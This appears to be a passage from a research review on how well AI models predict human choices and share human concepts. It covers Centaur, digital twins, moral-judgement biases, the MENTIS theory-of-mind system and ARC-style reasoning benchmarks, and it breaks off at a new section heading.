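Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the researchers had such a model to compare it with. The average improvement was useful but modest, and much of human behaviour remained unpredictable. Llama did almost as well as the specialist models without any special training.

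The comparison is a little unfair to the specialist models. Researchers normally fit such a model to a person's earlier choices and then use it to predict that person's later ones. Here the specialist models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, while Centaur could use each person's earlier choices in the transcript to adapt its predictions.

Centaur also gave some indication of when people would hesitate. People tend to take longer over a choice when several options seem about equally likely, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 per cent for the specialist models. These percentages include stable differences between people, such as some being generally slower, so they overstate how well any of these models could predict a new person's response times.

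### Does Centaur follow the task?

A model could predict choices well without grasping what the experiment is about. People who have just pressed J may tend to press J again, for example, and a model could learn this in any game. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, looked for such shortcuts by removing information that a participant would need. They used the four experiments on which Centaur had done best and changed the transcripts in three ways:

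1. They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round.
2. They deleted everything except the sequence of keys that the person had pressed.
3. They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever came before or after.

Centaur did worse after every change, so it had been using the information that was removed. But it still beat the specialist models on all four experiments when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns.

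The first and third changes are weaker evidence than they seem. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Even without the instructions, the record contains a description of a tree, the person's decision to reject it, and the 50 points they would have earned by accepting it. A human reader could work out the game from that. As for the order to output J, Centaur is meant to predict what the participant did, and the transcript shows that the participant often pressed something else. A good forecaster would expect someone who had been ignoring an order to keep ignoring it.

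The result with key presses alone is harder to dismiss. Patterns in a person's earlier choices can legitimately help predict the next one, but they have nothing to do with trees or gardens. If they are enough to beat a specialist model, beating one is poor evidence that Centaur understands the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the same concern.

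This test measured how well Centaur predicted people's answers, whether or not those answers were right. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* confuses this by reporting that Centaur kept choosing correct answers after the misleading instruction, which it gives as "Please choose option A". Ding told the magazine that the work wasn't meant to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, thought that four tasks were too few to refute the wider project but enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's creators did not respond to the magazine's questions.

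Newer evidence partly supports them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026) reports training 14 models of different sizes on the same data. A model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), given a larger set of added parameters than Centaur's, predicted new participants as well as a rebuilt Centaur with 70 billion. Predicting new people in familiar experiments is therefore easier than Centaur's size might suggest. Larger models did better on unfamiliar experiments. The researchers also found that the models changed which information they used to suit the task, which is hard to reconcile with pure shortcut learning.

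### Letting Centaur play alone

In the main tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and received the person's actual choice before predicting the next. Researchers who want to try out an experiment on simulated people need a model that makes the whole series of choices itself, which is harder.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a game of two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. People keep choosing the first machine for several rounds after the swap, then switch. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, because people usually do, but if it played the game by itself it would never leave the first machine.

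Centaur had some of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it played by itself it had only a weak tendency to switch machines, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own play looked more like that of a normal learner. However, the researchers generated the data for this game with a standard mathematical model of learning, not from real people.

In another game, people try unfamiliar options more when they have six free choices than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had used the same game as evidence in Centaur's favour, because it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and seemed to explore about as much as people did. Centaur could earn a similar total with different choices, but the two teams do seem to disagree about how it explores.

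The third test was a card-sorting game that Centaur hadn't trained on, in which players have to discover a hidden rule that changes from time to time. Centaur made many more mistakes than people did. It kept using old rules after they had changed, and it also stopped using rules that were still correct.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and that it could be made to respond in one millisecond. O'Grady (2025) reported his results in *Science*, and ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes the figures. Centaur's training data included an experiment in which people repeat lists of digits, so the data contained many examples of human forgetting. Centaur could evidently predict people's answers in that experiment without having a memory that fails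 like theirs.

These failures matter for anyone who wants to predict how people will behave in new situations. If a designer used Centaur to check whether customers could remember a 30-digit code, it might wrongly predict that they could.

### Prediction without explanation

Other critics argue that Centaur would be of little scientific interest even if it predicted perfectly. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring" because the researchers hadn't used a theory of the mind to build the model. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or otherwise, and calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the collection of experiments but complains that nobody put the model through severe tests.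 Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) also consider several of the claims made for Centaur unjustified.

Marcel Binz agreed in the same newspaper article that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes researchers will use it as a benchmark for their own theories. The *Nature* paper gives an example of how this could work, using an experiment in which people choose between two products that four experts have rated good or bad. Some experts are more reliable than others.

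1. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, to explain people's choices. It suggested that they count the good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.
2. They turned this into a formula. It fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur did.
3. They looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
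4. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new formula fitted the choices about as well as Centaur.

The final formula is short enough for anyone to read. Centaur showed that the choices were predictable and where the first explanation was wrong, though it did not explain the choices itself. This is a reasonable answer to the critics, but it is only one example from a small experiment.

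A system can anticipate people without a theory that would satisfy psychologists. Self-driving cars, for example, forecast where pedestrians will walk without one. But explanations help us judge when predictions will fail. We could not have predicted from Centaur's scores on familiar experiments that it would recall 256 digits, far more than people can.

### Forecasting experiments

Companies and governments often want to know whether a message will change people's minds before they pay to test it. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict this. They collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, totaling 105,165 people. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the message's effect is the difference between the two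 groups' average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a variety of Americans would, with and without each message, and calculated the effect in the same way.

GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects, which was as good as or better than human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

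However, GPT-4's predicted effects tended to be too large, which a correlation doesn't measure. A campaigner could use such forecasts to decide which of two messages to test first, but if she used them to estimate how many votes she'd gain, her estimate would probably be too high. The forecasts were also less accurate for nine very large studies that each compared many interventions, which is a harder task because the interventions all have the same aim and their effects often differ only slightly.

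GPT-4 is an old model. Newer models may forecast better, but researchers would have to test this on experiments that finished after those models were trained.

### Simulating particular people

Predicting how a group will react is very different from predicting how one of its members will. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to GPT-4o and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would.

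People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers had everyone repeat the survey two weeks later and used the result as a yardstick:

normalised accuracy = how often the simulation matches the person / how often the person matches their own earlier answers

The simulations matched people's answers to a long-running national survey about 69 per cent of the time, so about 31 answers in 100 were wrong. People matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. The claim that AI can copy a person with 85 per cent accuracy comes from dividing the first percentage by the second, and it misleadingly suggests that only 15 answers in 100 were wrong.

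Simulations given only facts such as a person's age, sex, race and politics reached 0.71. The interview improved accuracy, but most of the accuracy was possible without it. The simulations were less accurate at predicting what people did in economic games, where people decide how to share or invest money.

In 2025, Peng, Toubia and colleagues gave such "digital twins" a harder test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built the twins from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, using language models available that year. They then ran 19 new studies, many with material that nobody had seen before, on both the people and their twins.

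The twins' answers were 75 per cent accurate, but their correlation with those of the people they imitated was only about 0.2. The small table of moral ratings shows how both can be true. A twin that gives a typical answer to every question will seldom be far off, because most people's answers are fairly typical, but its answers won't show who is above or below the average. The twins accounted for roughly 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the differences between people.

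Simulated people based only on a demographic profile were just as accurate as the twins, but the personal details improved the correlation. The twins also beat some traditional statistical methods that need more data. They were better at social and personality questions than at political ones, and better at imitating people who were well educated, well paid and politically moderate. A company that tested a product on twins might therefore get the least useful results for the customers it already knew least about.

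Park and colleagues' results look better partly because their interviews covered some of the same ground as the survey. A model can easily predict how often someone prays if she has spent ten minutes talking about her church. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend using simulated participants to develop hypotheses and explore how whole populations might respond, but not to replace studies of real people, which seems right for now.

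### Expecting too much reason

The lottery that Centaur's training data describes is a good test of whether a system knows how people decide. To find what a lottery pays on average, we multiply each prize by its probability:

risky lottery: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points

safe lottery: 1.0 × 3 = 3 points

Someone who wanted the highest average payment would choose the risky lottery. The person in the transcript took the safe one. Many people do the same because they dislike the thought of ending up with nothing.

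In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3 to predict choices like this one, then compared the predictions with a large collection of human decisions. The models expected people to choose the option with the higher average payment more often than people really did. They also chose that option more often than people did when they simulated a person making the choice.

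People make a similar assumption when they infer what someone wants from a choice, and so do Baker and colleagues' models. Liu's team found that the language models and people drew very similar conclusions from others' choices. The language models seem to have learned how people expect one another to behave, which a lot of writing describes, but people facing a gamble behave differently from those expectations.

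Training a model on recorded choices is one way to keep it from overestimating how rational people are. Centaur was trained on data that included thousands of choices between gambles, and it predicted them better than a specialist model did. But these results come from 2024 models, and later models may predict less rational behavior without special training.

### Moral intuitions

Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. This suggested that a language model could stand in for people in at least some studies of moral judgement.

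Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models' ratings still matched people's after small changes in wording that greatly changed a scenario's meaning. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which the new version changes to "to shave him". People's ratings changed accordingly, but the models, which included GPT-4 and Centaur, often rated both versions much the same.

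A familiar description seems to outweigh the one detail that matters, as in the transparent bag example. The high correlation on the original scenarios was real, but it measured agreement on cases that differed in many obvious ways, such as murder and queue-jumping, which almost any reader can tell apart. Pairs of scenarios that differ by one word are a better test, as they are for common sense.

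Models can also have strong moral leanings of their own. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 on dilemmas such as whether to break a rule to prevent a greater harm.

Many people judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had this bias more strongly than people did, and usually favoured doing nothing. Most of them also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias people did not have. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to stay silent. The researchers compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was probably responsible for both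 biases.

The studies of moral judgement don't always separate making a judgement from predicting other people's. A model makes a judgement when asked how wrong an action is, and a prediction when asked how wrong most people would consider it. These are different abilities, which is why a doctor who isn't afraid of needles can still foresee that a patient will be. A model whose moral judgements are unusual could still predict public opinion very well, while one whose judgements happen to match the average might be unable to explain why anyone would disagree.

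A system's own judgements can affect its predictions if it predicts others by asking what it would do itself, as people do on the simulation account. Cheung and colleagues asked models to predict what a person would do in some cases and to give advice in others, so their results suggest that the biases can affect predictions too. Researchers could test for this with questions on which a model's own judgement is far from the public's. If its forecasts of public opinion on those questions were skewed towards its own view, it would be projecting.

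It is also unclear how often these studies measure intuition, because a person filling in a survey may answer in two seconds or think for a minute, and a reasoning model may write several paragraphs before answering. To test whether AI can anticipate quick judgements, researchers would need to collect human answers under time pressure and have the AI predict them.

### Do explicit beliefs and desires help?

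Centaur and the digital twins were not designed to represent beliefs or desires explicitly. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) tested whether doing so improves predictions of what people do next. Most existing "world models", which are systems that predict how a situation will change, represent only physical things. Suppose Alice has hidden Bob's present in the closet and he is searching the living room. A physical model can represent the present, the closet and Bob's position. To predict that Alice will send Bob to the kitchen, a system also has to represent that Bob doesn't know where the present is and that Alice wants to keep it a surprise.

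Their system, MENTIS, uses an existing language model without further training. It reads a story and six possible next actions, and then works through these steps:

1. It lists the physical facts and what each person believes, wants and feels.
2. It works out what the person in question can see and know.
3. It splits each possible action into a physical part, such as pointing at the kitchen, and a mental part, such as misleading Bob.
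4. It predicts how each action would change both the physical situation and people's minds.
5. It scores the six results for physical plausibility, for consistency with the person's beliefs and goals, and for social appropriateness.
6. A fixed rule picks the action with the best total.

The fourth step treats the next situation as having two parts:

P(next situation) = P(next physical state | current state, physical action) × P(next mental state | current state, physical action, mental action)

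"Current state" includes both facts and minds in each term. The mental part of the action appears only in the second term, because Alice's wish to mislead Bob can't move anything by itself; she has to point or speak.

Fei and Zhao wrote 448 test stories, some told in pictures or video, and used them to test eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The table gives the average F1 score, which in this test should be close to the percentage of correct answers.

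| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seeing only the six options, without the story | 31.3 |
| Answering directly | 63.3 |
| Reasoning first | 74.6 |
| Reasoning six times and taking a vote | 77.9 |
| Writing free notes about the situation first | 80.3 |
| Listing physical and mental states first | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 |
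| People | 98.5 |

The full MENTIS system outperformed the other methods with each of the eight models. GPT-4.1, the weakest model, scored 84.9 with MENTIS, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored with voting. MENTIS improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's direct answers most in stories about relations between people (26.4 points) and least in stories about objects and resources (14.0 points), as we'd expect if it helps by keeping track of mental states.

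Fei and Zhao's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that explicit mental states are essential for predicting human decisions. Removing mental states from MENTIS lowered its score by 12.1 points, but a model that reasons before answering can consider what a person believes, and it probably does. MENTIS without mental states did only about a point better than ordinary reasoning. The ablation shows that a system does badly when it has to ignore mental states, which hardly anyone would dispute. It doesn't show that the system needs a separate list of beliefs and desires. The clearest evidence for that is the 2.3-point gain from replacing free notes with a structured list, but the list covers physical facts too.

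Much of the remaining gain came from simulating and scoring all six actions, which probably takes more computation than the six rounds of reasoning that Fei and Zhao used for comparison. MENTIS's advantage over voting was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol (7.1 points) than for GPT-4.1 (11.7), so stronger models may need less of this help.

Replacing some of MENTIS's intermediate results with correct ones showed where it still went wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 90.7 before any corrections. Supplying the correct consequences of each action added 3.5 points, while supplying the correct description of the starting situation added 2.8. The system was therefore better at describing what people thought than at predicting how an action would change their thoughts. With all the corrections, it scored 97.0, nearly as high as people.

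A more basic limitation is that the people who built the test supplied the correct answers instead of recording what people did. The human score of 98.5 shows that readers agree about what Alice would do, but they can agree and still be wrong, as they often are about gambles. The scoring could make this worse because MENTIS marks down socially inappropriate actions and gives no credit for dangerous or illegal ones, so it would have trouble predicting crimes such as theft.

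*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) better isolates the effect of representing mental states explicitly, though in a much simpler setting. It studies neural networks that predict an agent's goal from its path. Two of them received the same training on what the agents believed and wanted. One could use this information in any way, while the other had to pass its prediction through a layer that explicitly represented beliefs and desires. The researchers then tested both on combinations of beliefs that were not in the training data.

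The network with the explicit layer did better in seven of eight comparisons and trailed by 0.21 percentage points in the eighth. Given the whole path of a new agent, it identified the agent's goal 55.9 per cent of the time, against 44.9 per cent for the other network. This fits the case for mind models, since the combinations of beliefs were new.

*Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes another design, which also carries a person's earlier mental states forward, so that someone who was angry a minute ago is probably still a little angry now. None of these systems has been tested, as Centaur was, on the choices of real people, which can surprise even their friends. A fair test would give two models the same data, but only one of them an explicit layer for beliefs and desires, and compare how well they predict what strangers did in an experiment neither model had seen.

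## Do AI systems have human concepts?

To anticipate how someone will react to a broken promise, a system has to treat the same things as promises that the person does. Someone who has the concept can define it, tell promises from predictions, recognise a promise in an unfamiliar setting and draw the usual conclusions from it. People who can do one of these things can usually do the others, so a teacher who hears a good definition rarely checks further. Language models are more likely to have some of these abilities without the others.

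### Good definitions, bad examples

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about those words, it answered that they didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) name this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They argue that it undermines the exams developers use to measure what language models understand.

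Teachers can't test students on every possible haiku, so they ask for a definition and perhaps an example. This works because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make that mistake both when defining haiku and when writing them.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example or definition as right or wrong, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a good test for people if, for every f in F_h,

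f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⟹ f = f*

Only people who have the concept get every question on the exam right. The same is true of language models if every misunderstanding a model might have is one that a person might also have. A model with a misunderstanding that no person would have could pass the exam without having the concept.

To test whether models have such misunderstandings, the researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to tell examples from non-examples, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on these three tasks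 for four of the models.

| | Sorting | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven models | 28 | 40 | 40 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the sorting column. Mancoridis and colleagues published sorting rates twice as high as these because they scaled the rates so that guessing would score 1.

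They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it separately which it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time. In another check, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered correctly that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer as incorrect. The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That conclusion explains little about the errors of DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself only 2 per cent of the time but got more than half of the editing questions wrong.

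*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study didn't test any people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, and many people use irony well but can't define it. The post also accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers, but it overcorrects by halving all three rates when only the sorting rate had been doubled. The examples of psychological biases were also odd test material, because they came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which bias, if any, a post shows.

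Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. When they credited a model with a concept only if it had also sorted several examples correctly, its later answers were only modestly more reliable. They also describe mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Their results are good evidence that a correct definition revealed little about how well these models could use a concept. Without human scores, we can't say how much more it would have revealed about a person.

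The study didn't cover the inferences that people draw from a concept. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's inconsistent reasoning about Jason and his fruit. Even if GPT-4o had the concept of wanting something, it didn't reliably conclude that Jason would go and get what he wanted.

### Which things belong together

Researchers can also compare how people and models organize many concepts at once. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues gave models, including GPT-3.5, the names of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They used 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects, to calculate 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' answers. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a food, and the dimensions resembled those the same method finds in people's choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*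 (2025) examines language models' internal representations of concepts and reports that they predict human judgements and resemble patterns of human brain activity.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for finer distinctions within categories. People consider some members of a category better examples than others, so an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash. The researchers digitised three studies from the 1970s in which people had rated the typicality of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these ratings with the embeddings of more than 40 downloadable models. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

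First, they used a standard algorithm to group the items by their embeddings. The groups matched human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Then they measured how close each item was to the name of its category, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with people's ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, but 0.38 for BERT, a much smaller model from 2018.

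Finally, they scored how economically each set of groups summarised the items:

score = complexity + distortion

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ n log₂ n

N is the number of items, n is the number in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. Complexity measures how much we learn about an item from knowing its group. If eight items form two groups of four, we learn 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and if they form four groups of two, we learn 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Smaller groups usually reduce distortion but increase complexity, so a low score means a good compromise between the two.

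The models' groups had lower, and therefore better, scores than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress concepts more and lose nuance, while people keep apparently wasteful detail because it helps them reason flexibly. But the algorithm that formed the models' groups makes them tight, which is one of the two things that improve the score. Human categories didn't develop to do well on this score, so their worse results aren't surprising.

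The result on typicality is more informative, though it concerns embeddings rather than answers. A model might answer that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin even if its embedding for "robin" is no closer to "bird" than its embedding for "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5, whose embeddings aren't public. These differences may be why their conclusions sound so different from Du's. A model needs only broad categories to pick the sofa as the odd one out beside a lion and a tiger, and Shani and colleagues' models had those too.

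An AI system can better anticipate people if it knows which examples of a category they consider typical. Someone who sends a household robot to fetch fruit expects something like an orange and would be surprised to get a squash, even though a squash is botanically a fruit.

### Words for sight, touch and movement

People learn what "kick" means partly by kicking things. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, tested whether models that have never kicked anything rate such words as people do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 4,442 words, following the same instructions as human raters. The questions included how good or bad a word's meaning is, how easy it is to picture, and how much people experience it through each sense or by moving each part of the body. The researchers averaged four rounds of ratings and calculated how closely the models' ordering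 of the words matched people's. The table gives the correlations.

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| Easy to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced by moving the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median for emotion, salience and mental imagery | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median for senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Both models matched people less well on the senses and movement. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most on the ratings most closely related to sight. Xu and colleagues suggest that the images were responsible, but acknowledge that this is hard to establish because OpenAI has published little about how else the two models differ.

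The size of the gap also depends on what GPT-4 is compared with. People disagree with one another about these ratings. On touch, taste, sight and hand movements, a single run of GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another, but it fell short of that level on several others.

Both models are old, but newer ones still differ from people in a related test. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties a concept brings to mind. It tested 21 models, including some of the most advanced at the time, and found a large and consistent difference in how people and models describe abstract concepts. Traditional theories hold that people connect even these concepts to what they sense and feel.

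Some philosophers doubt that words learned without experience mean anything. A description of an experience may often be enough to anticipate how people think, but people may not write down everything they have learned through their bodies.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, tests concepts with puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early results in which people solved 91 per cent of the ConceptARC puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25 per cent.

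By 2025 models had caught up with people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles when it received the grids as text, while people solved 73 per cent on their first attempts. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule it had found, and compared it with the rule the puzzle's designers intended.

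In one puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle of a row. The text version represents each colour by a digit, which is only a label. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the second smallest of the digits that occur least often. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer. If a row read 1, 4, 7, the intended rule and Claude's would both pick 4. But if the same colours appeared in the order 4, 1, 7, the middle would be 1 and Claude's rule would still pick 4.

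When the models could run computer code, about 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19 per cent of Claude's and about 7 per cent of people's. People also tended to describe objects and shapes, while the models more often described cells, rows and numbers.

The human figure may be too low, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind another 19 per cent of people's correct answers. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, people would have done about as badly as o3. People also saw coloured pictures, and might have noticed patterns in the digits if they had worked from text. Beger and colleagues reply that high scores on the text version, which researchers have used to argue that models reason with human-like abstractions, can't support that argument regardless of how people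 would handle digits.

Scores can also understate a model's ability. When the models received pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29 per cent even with code, but it gave the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. It often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so it could find the right rule and still produce the wrong picture.

To test a newer model, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". This change should make no difference to anyone who has found the rule, but GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 per cent in another. This suggests that the model relied partly on the usual digits, though unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for it to read.

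### Using the same rule in different ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought the idea of Potemkin understanding to these puzzles. A model that has found a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid, so they set five further tasks for each of 400 ARC puzzles:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
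- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, solved 87.6 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, and Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4 per cent. But Claude passed all five tasks on only 37.6 per cent, and Kimi on 38.6 per cent. The large difference between the two models on the usual score disappeared when they had to use the rules in other ways.

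Part of the drop comes from requiring the model to pass every task. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2 per cent of trials that repeated one task five times. Varying the tasks exposed some extra failures, but much of the problem seems to be that the model applies its rules unreliably, whatever the task.

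The researchers also report that models contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. When a model's program was right but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time. This percentage is a poor measure of how often such contradictions occur, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training, the five models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't give people the five tasks, so we don't know how much human scores would fall.

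Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency more simply, by giving models ten new grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. The best downloadable model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93 per cent of puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. On average, it got 63 per cent of grids right. If it had had that same chance on every grid, it would have got all ten right in about 1 per cent of puzzles. Qwen therefore seems to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and only a partial one for many others. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83 per cent) and badly on comparing objects (36 per cent) and counting (33 per cent).

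The team also examined how Qwen represents the puzzles internally. They calculated how often two puzzles of the same kind were closer together in its activations than two of different kinds (chance would give 50 per cent). At the layer with the clearest pattern, the figure was 73 per cent for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65 per cent for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts. The model therefore groups puzzles more by operation than by concepts like "inside and outside". People might also put all the recolouring puzzles together if asked to sort the set. Mondorf and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the model uses these groupings to find its answers.

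### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, replaces the puzzles with small games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by trying things. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it.

Scores then rose quickly, partly because of how the models kept track of a game. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a setup that also kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra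 scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

These results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat patterns from familiar puzzles. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, so it wasn't succeeding by trying everything. A game is also a harder test than a single grid, because a false rule that works on one level may fail on the next.

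The scores still don't show which rules the model used. They depend on the levels a player finishes and the actions it takes, so two different rules that recommend the same moves will earn the same score. Astra's notes offer some clues. One recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In a maze with guards, where Astra could write its own software, it created separate programs for the maze, the fighting and the patrols. Those names suggest that it divided up the game much as a person would. But it might treat a guard as a shape to avoid rather than as someone who can see. To find out, researchers could use a version of the game where guards notice only what they can see, put a guard behind a wall or turn him to face the other way, and check whether Astra changes its route.

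ARC Prize doesn't treat the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Everyday concepts are seldom so clearly defined. For example, people have no fixed rules for deciding whether a remark was an insult.

### When people assume a shared concept

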